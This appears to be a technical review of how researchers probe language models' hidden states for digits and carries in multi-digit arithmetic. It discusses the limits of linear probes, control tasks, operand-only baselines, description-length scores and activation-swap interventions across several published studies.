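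T_k is a good target because it contains everything the model needs for the current digit. Its last digit is s_k, and it depends on every product a_i · b_j with i + j ≤ k through the carry. The linear probes indicate that the successful model encodes these long-range dependencies, while the model trained without working does not.

The size of a regression's error matters more here than its correlation with the true total. A regression given the operand digits but not their products could explain about 83% of the variance in the product of two random digits, but an estimate of T_k has to be accurate to within half a unit to determine s_k.

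Attention patterns suggest how the successful model collects the products. At successive positions, its first layer attends to pairs of operand digits and stores information about their products. Its second layer retrieves what it needs from those earlier positions. The researchers call this caching and retrieving.

They also found that six simple periodic patterns explain a median of 99% of the variance in how the final hidden states relate to the ten digits. Six such patterns would explain about 56% of the variance in random data, so the regularity is real. The perfect fit they report after adding the remaining frequencies is uninformative, because ten patterns can reproduce any ten numbers.

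In the last row of the table, the probe is used as a training method. The researchers attached linear regressions to two attention heads in the second layer, then trained the whole network both to do its normal task and to make the regressions predict T_k accurately. This raised accuracy on the normal task from about 1% to 99%. Finding T_k with a probe would prove little here, because the network was trained to make it readable. But the gain in accuracy suggests that ordinary training had failed because the network lacked the column total.

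Wei argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the problem as a single line of digits and processing it in a fixed number of steps. Long multiplication on paper involves only neighbouring cells. To show this, Wei placed the products of two binary numbers on a grid and trained a network with 321 weights to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network correctly multiplied every tested pair, up to 4,096 bits.

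This shows that multiplication can be local, but the network had three advantages that a transformer lacks when it writes a product directly. The grid already contained every product a_i · b_j, training supplied the correct next state at every step, and the network could take more steps for longer numbers. Wei's result therefore changes the explanation of why multiplication is difficult more than what a probe should look for in a transformer.

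### What happens when the leading digit comes first?

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small six-layer transformers to write four-digit by four-digit products from the leading digit without intermediate steps, a task that requires lookahead. They trained the models on a million examples, which included many more products with many carries than random sampling would give.

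The models did much better with a space between digits, as in "0 0 0 5 6 0 8 8". The three runs with spaces got 89%, 80% and 78% of products right, while the only run without spaces got 1%. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space gives the model a free position just before each digit, where it can prepare that digit without also representing the previous one. They have not tested this against other explanations, such as the extra computation that more positions allow, or easier alignment of the columns.

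The models learned the two outermost digits first and the two middle digits last, as Deng and colleagues' shortcut account would predict. But further analysis shows that these models do represent carries, so a U-shaped accuracy curve is compatible with a partly learned carry procedure.

Satariyan and colleagues projected the hidden states at the spaces onto a few dimensions that preserve most of their structure, rather than training probes on them. After the fourth layer, the states before the thousands digit form a ring, with position around the ring corresponding to the incoming carry, from 0 to 30. After the last layer, the states group by the digit the model is about to write. Scalar regression could confuse carries on such a ring, just as it can confuse digits on a circle.

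To test whether the model uses these states, they replaced the hidden state at one space with the state from another product. The two products had different carries into the chosen column, but nearly always the same column sum. If the model then writes the digit that the new carry implies, the replacement has transferred the carry. For the thousands digit, replacing a state that had a carry of 10 with one that had a carry of 5 worked in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Replacing the state after the sixth and last layer would not test this, because that state alone determines the digit.

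Because the matched pairs have equal column sums, replacing the carry c_k has the same effect as replacing the column total T_k, so a successful transfer cannot show which of the two the state contains. Satariyan and colleagues point out that pairs with different column sums could distinguish the two possibilities.

The carry reaches the next digit to the left, s_4, by a different route. Replacing the state at the space before s_4 had no effect until after the fifth layer, and then changed s_4 as expected in only 15% of cases. In earlier layers, replacing the state at the space before s_5, the digit the model writes just before s_4, changed s_4 as expected in 36% to 39% of cases.

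This is direct evidence of lookahead for a carry, though not for a digit. The model needs the carry into the 10^4 column to work out s_5, because that column carries into the 10^5 column. It then reuses the carry when it writes s_4. A probe for s_4 at the earlier space could miss this lookahead, since the carry alone does not determine the digit.

The remaining errors are mostly in the two middle digits, and the wrong digit is almost always off by 1. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause this, but so would a small error in a digit's position on its circle.

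## What does high probe accuracy show?

High accuracy shows that a probe can get a digit out of a hidden state. It does not show that the language model put the digit there. The operands are in the prompt, and attention can copy them to the equals sign. If the hidden state there contains 147 and 255, a probe trained on thousands of sums might do the addition itself. The 2 of 402 would then first appear in the probe's output, and the model would have done nothing but keep its inputs. (Whether a model uses a digit that it does encode is a separate question, which requires interventions.)

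This rival explanation is much more plausible for some digits than for others, because a linear probe can do only very limited arithmetic.

### What a linear probe can compute by itself

Suppose a hidden state encodes the operands 147 and 255 as quantities, so that some weighted sum of its entries equals 147 + 255. Each leading digit of the result then corresponds to an interval of that sum, and the carry into the hundreds depends only on whether the numbers formed by the operands' last two digits add up to at least 100. A probe could therefore predict the leading digit and every carry perfectly even if the model had not begun to add.

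The units digit is different because it wraps around from 9 to 0. Let a and b be the operands' units digits, and suppose the hidden state stores them separately, meaning that it is the sum of one part that depends only on a and another that depends only on b. Each part can take any form, such as a quantity, a point on a circle or ten yes-or-no indicators. Any linear score is then also the sum of one number that depends only on a and another that depends only on b.

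Take two possible units digits, k and k′, and write D(a) + E(b) for the probe's score for k minus its score for k′. A perfect probe needs:

- D(a) + E(b) > 0 for every pair whose sum ends in k
- D(a) + E(b) < 0 for every pair whose sum ends in k′

Ten pairs (a, b) have a sum ending in k, and each value of a and each value of b occurs in exactly one of them. Their ten score differences therefore add up to D(0) + … + D(9) + E(0) + … + E(9). The ten pairs for k′ also use every value once, so their differences add up to the same total. Perfect separation would require that total to be both positive and negative, which is impossible, so a linear probe cannot perfectly separate even two of the ten units digits.

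A probe can be imperfect and still score well, so it helps to know the highest accuracy it can reach. The sums 1 + 1 = 2 and 6 + 6 = 12 both end in 2, while 1 + 6 = 7 and 6 + 1 = 7 both end in 7. Each pair of sums has one 1 and one 6 on each side of the plus sign, so by the same argument, a linear probe gets at most three of the four right. All 100 digit pairs fall into 25 such groups, so the limit is 75%. Giving the probe the operands' other digits does not raise this limit, because those digits can stay the same within a group.

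A probe can reach this limit if the state stores a and b as quantities. The probe reads off a + b and gives the right last digit for totals from 4 to 13, which cover 75 of the 100 pairs. The tens digit has the same limit for the same reason.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy without the hidden state | Best linear probe on separately stored operands |
|---|---|---|
| A carry | about 50% | 100% |
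| s_2 of a three-digit result | 23% | 100% |
| s_1 | 11% | 75% |
| s_0 | 10% | 75% |

The limits in the last column follow from the argument, assuming random digits, and are not published measurements. They show that the same accuracy can be stronger evidence on one digit than on another. If a model has only stored its operands, a probe could still reach 95% on s_2, but not on s_0. It could, however, reach 60% on s_0, which is six times chance.

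An accuracy above 75% on s_0 shows that the state combines the two units digits in some way. It does not show that the model has computed their sum, because nonlinear layers can mix two inputs without computing anything useful from them. The 75% limit applies only to linear probes, since a nonlinear probe with enough units can learn any function of two digits.

For Llama-3-8B, the important number is therefore the accuracy on s_0, which Baeumel and colleagues describe only as high.

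### The correct digit behind a wrong answer

The rival explanation is most plausible for Sun and colleagues' study, because they probed only the leading digit. They studied the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. On 319,972 sums with results below 1,000, the model made 3,329 errors, and all but one of those answers had a wrong hundreds digit. About two thirds also had a wrong tens digit, and 16% had a wrong units digit.

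They selected 800 of these sums, with 100 for each first digit (2 to 9) that the model wrote, and balanced right and wrong answers. They trained the probes on 560 sums and tested them on the other 240. The probes used hidden states at the equals sign of a sum that followed two solved examples. Chance accuracy is 12.5% because the model's first digit takes only eight values.

Scalar regression failed at every layer. The other three types of probe became more accurate through the layers, reaching about 92% on the digit the model wrote and more than 90% on the correct digit.

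Because the selection is balanced, a probe that always predicted the model's own digit would be correct on only half of these sums. To reach 90% accuracy, a probe has to predict the correct digit in at least 80% of the sums that the model gets wrong. The hidden state therefore contains information about the correct digit that is not reflected in the model's output.

Accuracy on an ordinary mix of sums would be much weaker evidence, because a probe that only copies the model's digit scores high when most of the model's answers are right. Wen and colleagues got 94.9% accuracy when probing Qwen3-4B for the correct digit. But when they replaced Qwen's digits with the predictions of a probe for the correct digit, they fixed only 32% of the wrong digits and made about 2% of the right ones wrong.

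### Did these probes do the adding?

Sun and colleagues tested whether the result probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, they trained nonlinear probes to read the operands' six digits, with accuracies from 88% to 100%. They argued that if the result probes were doing the addition, those probes should succeed wherever the operands are readable, but they became accurate only in much later layers.

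The comparison is sensible but leaves several gaps. Reading one operand digit is easier to learn than reading several and adding them, and 560 examples may be too few for the harder task. Errors also accumulate, since all six readings would be right only 78% of the time if they were independent. The sums that the model gets wrong are probably the ones where most of the digits matter.

A bigger gap is that the probes at layer 5 were nonlinear, so their success doesn't show that a linear probe could use the operands there. If the middle layers convert the operands into quantities along a straight line, a linear probe could add them from then on, and its accuracy on the leading digit would rise with depth, as Sun and colleagues observed. They could check this by trying to read the operands with linear probes in the late layers. If the operands were no longer readable in layers where the result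 is, the probe could not be adding them.

They think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result, and they do not claim to have found a clean copy of the correct answer. That seems right to me. The probes find the first digit more easily in the late layers than at layer 5, but they could be detecting the digit itself, the carry or the approximate size of the sum.

Sun and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's first digit was right. Most were more than 90% accurate, and some came close to 95%. A probe could score this well just by detecting hard sums, without comparing the model's answer to a correct one stored inside the model. Suppose that all the wrong answers came from sums whose tens digits add to 9. A probe that only detected such sums would flag every wrong answer and about 10% of the right ones, so it would be about 95% accurate on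 a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Comparing wrong answers with right answers to equally hard sums would test whether the probes rely on difficulty.

Sun and colleagues also applied detectors trained on plain sums to addition steps in word problems, written in the form a+b=c, and got about 85% accuracy. This shows that the model's encoding is fairly consistent, but a probe that adds the operands itself could also transfer, because the operands still come just before the equals sign. In free-form solutions, with probes trained on numbers of three to five digits, the softmax classifier was 87% accurate on the model's digit but only 64% accurate on the correct one. The information about the correct digit seems to depend more on the format. Results were similar for subtraction and for Phi-3, another small model. Sun and colleagues also asked Gemma to redo the steps that a detector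 had flagged, which corrected at most 12% of the flagged errors.

### Controls with random labels

Giving a probe a task that the language model cannot have learned can show how much the probe can do alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for parts of speech, using ELMo, a language model that predates large transformers. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity".

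| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes appear equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear one can learn almost any labelling of the words, and even the linear one memorises a great deal. Hewitt and Liang made the nonlinear probe more selective by shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which hardly changed its accuracy on the real tags.

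This method needs some adjustment for sums. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a tag for each word and apply it in new sentences. Baeumel and colleagues' 5,000 sums are all different, so if each sum were given a random digit, no probe could predict the digits in the test set. However, each of the 100 pairs of units digits occurs in about 45 of the 4,500 training sums. A control task could therefore assign a random digit to each pair, so that every sum of a number ending in 7 and a number ending in 5 gets the label 3, for example. A probe that did well on this task could construct arbitrary functions of the two digits from the hidden state, so its success on the real s_0 would mean little.

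*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a high control score must come from the probe alone. Its own probing method scored 74% on randomly assigned tags, even though other tests had suggested it was the most selective method compared. For sums, the source of a high control score hardly matters, because the probe could be computing the result whether the probe is powerful or the state makes the operand digits very easy to use.

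A more specific control would use the units digit of the difference. For 147 and 255, the real label is the last digit of 7 + 5, and the control label is (7 − 5) mod 10. The two tasks have the same inputs, the same chance level and the same 75% limit for separately stored operands. A probe that does its own arithmetic should be about equally accurate on both. If the model has added the numbers, the probe should be much more accurate on the sum.

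Shuffling the real labels among the examples is a simpler control. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this ten times and averages the results. For regression probes, it reports the share of the control error that the real probe removes, 1 − (real error / control error). With shuffled units digits, the safest strategy is to predict 4.5 every time, which is off by 2.5 on average. A real probe with an average error of 0.5 would therefore remove 80% of the control error.

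Shuffling the labels can reveal mistakes in the procedure, and it shows how high the best of 32 layers scores by chance. It can't detect a probe that adds the operands itself instead of reading the model's result, because shuffling breaks the label's link to both the operands and the result.

Shuffling labels within groups is more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives each position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the second control at all 50 combinations of task and layer in the main analysis.

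For s_1, the matching control would shuffle the labels among addition problems with the same tens column sum. After shuffling, a probe can reach about 55% accuracy, the most that the tens column sum alone allows. Any higher accuracy on the real labels must come from information about the units.

### Baselines without a trained model

The most direct test of the rival explanation, that the probe itself computes the result digits, is to train a probe on the operands alone, without a language model. For the sum of two three-digit numbers, the input is 60 indicators, one for each possible value of each of the six operand digits. A softmax classifier trained on these indicators shows how accurately a linear probe can compute each result digit from the prompt.

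*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) runs this baseline on a related task. Small transformers read a number n in base 8 and write the next number in its Collatz sequence, which is n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if n is odd. The paper compares probes on a trained network with probes on the input digits alone and probes on an untrained network with random weights.

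| What the probe reads | n mod 16 | Carry into the second-lowest digit | Leading digit of the next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input digits only | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Untrained network | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Trained network | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

Only accuracy on the leading digit distinguishes the trained network from the baselines, so perfect accuracy on the first two targets shows nothing about what the network has learned. A random-label control would not have revealed this problem, because classifiers trained on random labels stayed at chance on every representation.

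The digits that are easy in the Collatz task are hard in addition, and vice versa. In the Collatz task, n mod 16 depends only on the last two digits of a single number, whereas s_0 in a sum depends on two separate digits and wraps around. The leading digit is hard in the Collatz task because the rule depends on whether n is even and the answers vary in length, but the leading digit of a three-digit sum requires only thresholds. Determining which digits are safe to probe therefore requires running the baseline on the same task.

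Random layers in the untrained network mixed the input digits enough to raise a linear probe's accuracy from 61% to 85%. An untrained copy of Llama might likewise raise a probe's accuracy on s_0 above the 75% limit, so the trained model's score has to exceed both 75% and the copy's score. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that probes could predict remainders in the Collatz task well above chance even from a randomly initialised Pythia-160M, a small standard language model.

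An untrained copy is an incomplete control, though, because a trained model may carry the operands to the equals sign in a much more usable form without adding them. Chen and colleagues' prompt to ignore the formula and answer "apple" is a useful additional control because it keeps the trained weights and the operands but removes the need for a sum.

Accuracy can also mislead when researchers compare layers. A linear probe for parts of speech got 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but Hewitt and Liang found that selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from words being easier to recognise there. Similarly, a probe for a result digit could do better on a later layer because the operands are easier to read there.

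### How many examples does the probe need?

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn this difference into a score. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the hidden states, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total number of bits is

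L = n_1 log2 K − Σ log2 p(label)

n_1 is the number of labels in the first block, and K is the number of classes. The sum covers all later labels, and p is the probability that the latest probe assigns to the correct label.

Sending the units digits of 4,500 sums without a probe takes 4,500 × 3.32, or about 14,950 bits. Suppose a probe gives all ten digits equal probability for the first 450 sums, and then gives the right digit a probability of 99%. The total is about 1,550 bits. For a second probe that ends up equally accurate but needs 3,600 sums to get there, the total is about 11,970 bits.

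In Voita and Titov's experiments, description length was more reliable than accuracy. On ELMo's lowest layer, a nonlinear probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity would be negative. But encoding the random tags took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. In another comparison, encoding the part-of-speech tags took 192,000 bits with a trained layer and 294,000 with random weights, although the accuracies were only two percentage points apart.

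For s_0, a short description would suggest that the state already groups sums by their last digit, and a long one that the probe has to construct the digit from something else. The score helps less with s_2 and the carries, because a threshold on the operands' size is also simple enough for a probe to learn from few examples. The score would be useful for Yan's probes, which seemed to find the units digit at different layers but had different numbers of training examples.

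### Sums with unfamiliar digit pairs

A random split of the sums does not test whether a probe has learned a lookup table. With 4,500 training sums, nearly every pair of units digits in the test set has occurred many times in training. If the hidden state mixes the digits enough to allow it, a probe could have learned the result for each pair separately, such as that 7 and 5 give 2 and that 8 and 4 give 2.

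To keep a probe from scoring well by memorising pairs of units digits, a researcher can leave some pairs out of its training data. For example, the training data could exclude all sums with units digits of 7 and 5, in either order, and the test could contain only those sums. The probe should still predict 2 if the model represents the units digit of the result in the same way as it does for 8 + 4 or 1 + 1, but should fail if the probe has only memorised pairs.

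This test doesn't rule out every probe that does its own computation. A rule based on the size of a + b would also work on new pairs if their total is between 4 and 13. Such a rule can't exceed 75% accuracy over all pairs, so the held-out pairs should include totals from 0 to 3 and from 14 to 18, where it would always be wrong.

### Which controls did the digit studies run?

The studies of result digits report few of these controls. Baeumel and colleagues describe no control task, shuffled labels, untrained model, operand-only baseline or split by digit pairs for their probing experiment. Sun and colleagues report none of these either, apart from the comparison with the operands at layer 5.

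Fu and colleagues probed for the remainder after division by 7, and Levy and Geva probed in other bases. These probes are similar to control tasks, but they used numbers from the model's input rather than results it had to compute.

Dalton leaves out the digit probes at answer tokens so that a probe can't copy the answer, and uses equal numbers of carries and non-carries so that it can't exploit an uneven mix of labels. Neither precaution prevents a linear probe from computing a carry from the operands, since a carry is a threshold.

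Baeumel and colleagues' comparison between models provides a partial control for s_0. Mistral and Llama received the same operands, and the probes had the same form and number of training sums. If such probes could easily add whatever operand digits reach the equals sign, they should have scored well above 0.24 on Mistral. They did not, which makes it less likely that the probes on Llama succeeded by adding. The comparison is not decisive, because Llama reads each operand as a single token and so may bring the operands to the equals sign in a form that is easier for the probes to use. An untrained copy of Llama and the difference-digit control, both using the same 5,000 sums, would test this directly.

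## What does low probe accuracy show?

Baeumel and colleagues take the linear probe's low accuracy on s_0, the units digit of the answer, as evidence that single-digit models disregard the units column, including cascading carries, when they write the hundreds digit. This inference rests on two false assumptions, that a low score means no information about the column is present and that a cascade depends on the units digit of the answer.

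### Some information is present

If the best layer's probe accuracy was close to the published bound of 0.24, it was about ten standard errors above chance, so the hidden state contains some information about the units digit.

A low probe score can mean that the network represents a coarser variable well, but not the full answer the probe is looking for. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studies networks that track how a series of shuffles rearranges three objects. There are six possible orders, so a random guess is right one time in six. In one type of network, from about the second layer, a linear probe gives the right order a probability of one third. At that depth, the network represents only whether the shuffles amount to an even or an odd number of swaps, which narrows the six orders to three.

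The wrong answers of the s_0 probe could reveal whether something similar happens in addition:

- If the state contained only the carry out of the units column, the best probe would always answer 0 or 9, the most common digits with and without a carry.
- If it contained only whether s_0 is odd or even, wrong answers would still be odd when s_0 is odd and even when it is even.
- If it contained a rough estimate of the units sum, most wrong answers would be off by one or two.

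This check needs no new probes, only a count of which digits the existing ones confuse. Baeumel and colleagues report accuracy alone.

### The units digit does not determine the carry

In a cascade, the hundreds digit depends on c_1, the carry out of the units column. The sums 147 + 255 = 402 and 141 + 251 = 392 both end in 2, and in both the tens digits add to 9. Only the first has a carry out of the units column, because 7 + 5 = 12 and 1 + 1 = 2. A model that encoded only s_0 = 2 from the units column could not determine whether the hundreds digit is 4 or 3.

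With random digits, ten of the 100 pairs of units digits give any particular last digit k. Of these, k + 1 pairs add up to k and produce no carry, and the other 9 − k add up to k + 10 and do. So:

P(carry | s_0 = k) = (9 − k)/10

The probability of a carry is 90% when the units digit of the sum, s_0, is 0, 70% when it is 2, 50% when it is 4, and 0% when it is 9. Choosing the more likely outcome for each value of s_0 would predict the carry correctly 75% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing that there is none.

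The carry gives even less information about the digit, about 0.28 of the 3.32 bits needed to specify s_0. A model could compute c_1, use it for the hundreds digit and discard everything else about the units until it has to write them. This would be an efficient way to write 402, but a probe for s_0 would have an accuracy of at most 0.19.

A model might also represent the units sum only approximately. The table shows how well the best linear probe could do if the hidden state contained t_0 plus a normally distributed error. These figures are calculated for random digits, not measured in a model.

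| Standard deviation of the error | Accuracy on s_0 | Accuracy on c_1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 89% |
| 5 | 12% | 73% |

An error of one or two units usually makes the last digit wrong but changes the carry only when the sum is close to 10. If the error had a standard deviation of 1.5, the probe's accuracy on the digit would be 0.24, even though the state contains enough information to determine nearly nine out of ten carries.

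The models' answers are compatible with estimates of this quality. In two of the carry sets the tens digits add to 9, one with a carry from the units and one without. Across these two sets, Gemma 2 9B gets an average of 87% of hundreds digits right and Mistral-7B gets 74%. This shows that a probe can score below 0.24 on s_0 even when the model makes substantial use of the units column, though it doesn't show that either model estimates the units sum in this way.

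### What would a probe for the carry add?

Probing c_1 directly would test the variable that matters. It would also be a fairer test, because there are two classes instead of ten, so the same 4,500 sums include at least 2,000 examples of each class.

Low probe accuracy on the carry c_1 would be much more informative than low accuracy on s_0. The carry depends only on whether the units sum reaches a threshold, so if a linear probe could not read it, the state almost certainly would not contain a usable linear estimate of that sum. High accuracy on c_1 would not prove that the model had computed the carry, since a linear probe can compute it from stored operands.

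In Yan's experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, probe accuracy levelled off at an earlier layer for this carry than for the result digits, so probe results for the carry can differ from those for the digits. But Llama needs the units digit anyway, because it writes all three digits in one token. Yan doesn't state any probe accuracies for Mistral.

Wen and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-4B, which has single-digit tokens, and it reads the carry into the current column with 96.8% accuracy. This is evidence of lookahead, but perhaps only by one column. They used sums of three numbers and balanced the carries. Under those conditions, the best guess from the next column's sum alone would be right about 96% of the time. Their result therefore leaves open whether the model's state contains anything about the columns beyond the next one.

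A better test would use only sums in which the next column alone doesn't determine the carry. For the hundreds digit, these are sums whose tens digits add to 9. Baeumel and colleagues' limits on operands and results allow 320,400 ordered pairs, and about 32,000 of them meet this condition. A researcher could train a probe for c_1 on part of this set and test it on the rest. If the state contained nothing about the units, accuracy would stay near 61%, the share of these sums whose units do not carry. That share is higher than the 55% for all possible pairs of units digits because the limit of 999 on results excludes more sums with a carry than without one.

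The original digit probes provide a weak version of this test. When the tens digits add to 9, s_1 is 0 if the units carry and 9 if they do not, so decoding s_1 amounts to decoding c_1. In the appendix to the first version of their paper, Baeumel and colleagues report that s_1 is poorly represented in exactly these cases. This supports the negative interpretation more directly than the score on s_0 does. But only about 450 of the 4,500 training sums had tens digits adding to 9, and the probe had to learn all ten digits at once, so it may have learned this distinction badly.

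Even c_1 could be the wrong variable to probe for, because a model might estimate whether 47 + 55 reaches 100 without computing 7 + 5 as a separate step. When the tens digits add to 9, c_1 equals c_2, so the restricted test would still detect the result of such an estimate. On other sums, a probe for c_1 could miss it.

### Four ways to miss a digit

Dalton faced the same difficulty with a different null result. Probes could read carries in Olmo-3-7B, but swapping activations did not reliably change the carries in the model's answers. Dalton notes that the model may represent carries in a distributed or nonlinear way, but the swaps may also have targeted the wrong location, used a poorly fitted method or relied on a mistaken assumption about what the model represents as a carry. Probes can fail for similar reasons.

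**The digit may not be linearly separable.** If a state stores only the size of the result, a linear probe can hardly decode the result's last digit from it.

Training a nonlinear probe on the same states would help test whether the digit is present but not linearly separable. A high score would need a control, because a nonlinear probe can add two stored units digits itself. Also training the probe to predict the last digit of their difference would show how much it can compute on its own. If the nonlinear probe also stayed near 0.24 with enough data, a lack of linear separability would be an unlikely explanation for the linear probe's low accuracy.

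Another check avoids choosing a form of probe. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, object that probe scores depend on the probe's capacity, the amount of data and the training settings. They instead train a network to compress groups of hidden states into a limited set of codes, then count how often each pair of codes occurs together. From those counts they compute the mutual information

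I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

This measure is zero if the codes are independent and grows with any kind of dependence, linear or not. For sums, one could compare the codes at the equals sign with those at the position where the model writes s_0.

I doubt this would settle the question for carries. Both positions can contain information about the operands, so their codes could be related even if the model had computed nothing in advance. The compressor also learns to reconstruct the whole state, and may drop a signal as small as a carry. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare the values only within one experiment.

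**The probe may have too few training examples.** A state has 3,584 entries in Gemma 2 9B and 4,096 in Mistral-7B, so 4,500 training sums give barely more than one example per entry. A probe can then fit chance patterns in the training set and miss a weak but real signal.

Plotting accuracy against the number of training sums would show whether the probe had too little training data. If accuracy were still rising at 4,500 sums, the bound of 0.24 would reflect the amount of data as much as the model. The operand range allows a set about 70 times larger. A researcher could also add a small vector for each units digit to Mistral's hidden states and scale up the vectors until the probe could decode the digit. This would show how strong a digit signal must be for this design to detect it.

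Probe accuracy may be low because the researcher probed the wrong token or layer. In Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on the digits stayed close to chance through the early and middle layers, then rose suddenly at layer 24. Their probes were already nonlinear, so a more flexible probe would not have helped at layer 20. Baeumel and colleagues probed after every layer, which largely removes this problem.

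However, the probes read only the last token of the prompt. The model has received all six operand digits by the last digit of the second operand. It could compute something about the units there and retrieve it at least three tokens later, at the position where it writes s_0. Training probes at every token from the last operand digit onward would show whether it does.

Probing the wrong token is less of a concern for the hundreds digit, s_2, because anything that affects it has to reach the last token's hidden state by the final layer. But the carry need not be separately readable there. Attention could bring it in late and add it straight to the hundreds digit, so that the state after that layer represents 4 without any distinct sign of why it is not 3. Wen and colleagues also probed the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps separately, and found that carry information rose most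 sharply after attention. Probing the steps separately could also reveal a carry that is readable only briefly.

**The labels may differ from what the model will write.** A state might predict the model's own units digit while the researcher scores the probe against the correct one. Retraining the probe on the model's output would reveal the difference. This mismatch cannot explain the low accuracy on two-operand sums, because Mistral-7B writes the correct units digit (s_0) in 95.4% of them and Gemma-7B in 98.0%, according to the first version of the paper. A probe that read Mistral's future digit perfectly would score at least 0.95 on a typical test set. The choice of labels would matter for longer sums, since Mistral gets the units digit right only 49% of the time with five operands.

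### How good is the negative evidence?

The strongest support for Baeumel and colleagues' reading is that the same probe design works on s_0 in Llama-3-8B, whose hidden states are as wide as Mistral's. The method is therefore unlikely to fail in general.

But Llama must output the units digit s_0 at that step, while Mistral doesn't output it until two tokens later, so any early representation of the digit in Mistral could be much weaker or take another form. The comparison shows that Mistral lacks a representation of the units digit as prominent as Llama's, but not that it lacks one altogether. It also does not test the carry.

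The low score suggests that in Mistral and Gemma, precise information about the units digits does not reach the equals sign in a linearly usable form. If their states contained both operands' units digits as precise quantities, a linear probe could reach 0.75 on s_0 by adding them. Under the noise model in the table above, a well-trained probe should also have scored above 0.24 if the states held an estimate of the units sum with an error well below 1.5 units.

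The other main evidence is that the writing errors cluster where a model without further lookahead would fail. This is good evidence that the models use the units digits unreliably at this point, but not that they don't use them at all, since without them a model could not score as well on both carry sets.

So the units digit of the answer, s_0, is mostly unreadable when the models write the hundreds digit, s_2, but the units column still has some influence on s_2. It is fair to conclude that the models do not have s_0 ready at that point, though saying that they make no use of the units column would be too strong.

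Measuring the digit, the carry and the written answer in the same model would distinguish between the remaining possibilities. In the table below, a value is "readable" if a linear probe at the equals sign beats its controls, with c_1 tested on sums whose tens digits add to 9. "Written correctly" means that the model gets the hundreds digit right on these sums both with and without a carry from the units. Both cases are needed because a model that always added a carry would get every sum with a units carry right. Mistral and the Gemma models belong in the rows where s_0 is not readable, and their results for "written correctly" fall between yes and no.

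| s_0 readable? | c_1 readable? | Written correctly? | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The state contains the later digit and the carry; an intervention must show whether the model uses them |
| Yes | Yes | No | The information is present but does not reach the hundreds digit reliably |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | The model computes the last digit separately from the carry, or represents the carry in another form |
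| No | Yes | Yes | The model looks ahead for the carry without preparing the digit |
| No | Yes | No | The carry is too weak or arrives too late, or the probe computes it from the operands |
| No | No | Yes | The probes miss something, since the model needs the units to write these sums correctly |
| No | No | No | The model probably does not look as far as the units |

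## Does the model use the later digits, and is that planning?

A digit can be readable from a hidden state without affecting what the model writes. To test this, researchers replace part of the model's internal activity with activity from another sum and see whether the answer changes to match. Such experiments show that the next column influences the digit a model is writing, but not that the model has prepared any later digit. Recent definitions of planning require more than preparing a later digit.

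### Swapping one digit at a time

*Modular Arithmetic* searches a model's feed-forward networks for neurons (single entries in a network's activity) that respond to one digit position. The search uses 1,000 sums without carries, each preceded by one solved example. For every neuron and every digit position, the researchers compute a Fisher score:

F = Σ_c n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ_c n_c σ_c²

Here, c is a pair of operand digits at that position, such as 7 and 1 in the units of 347 + 231. In total, n_c sums have that pair, and the neuron's activity on them has mean μ_c and variance σ_c². The neuron's mean activity over all sums is μ. The score is high if the activity differs a lot between pairs but little among sums that share a pair.

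If a neuron's score is F, the digit pair explains F/(1 + F) of its variance, which is a third at a score of 0.5 and half at a score of 1. A neuron unrelated to the digits would score about 0.06 by chance, because the 1,000 sums are spread over the 55 digit pairs that produce no carry. The researchers try thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 and treat the neurons above the threshold as that position's circuit.

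They then run the model on two sums, called the base and the source, and copy the activity of one group of neurons from the source to the base at the last token of the prompt. For example, copying the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573. In the test pairs, the two sums share one operand and differ in all three digits of the other. The next table gives results for 200 addition pairs per model in which the second operand changes. All of these models write a three-digit answer as one token.

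| Model | Neurons swapped | Probability of the original answer (points) | Probability of the intended answer (points) | Answers that switched as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Units | −78.9 | +30.9 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tens | −57.3 | +22.8 | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | Hundreds | −77.0 | +45.6 | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | Units | −36.9 | +23.2 | 24% |
| Llama-3-70B | Tens | −28.7 | +17.7 | 15% |
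| Llama-3-70B | Hundreds | −41.4 | +29.7 | 33.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Units | −86.2 | +27.8 | 44% |
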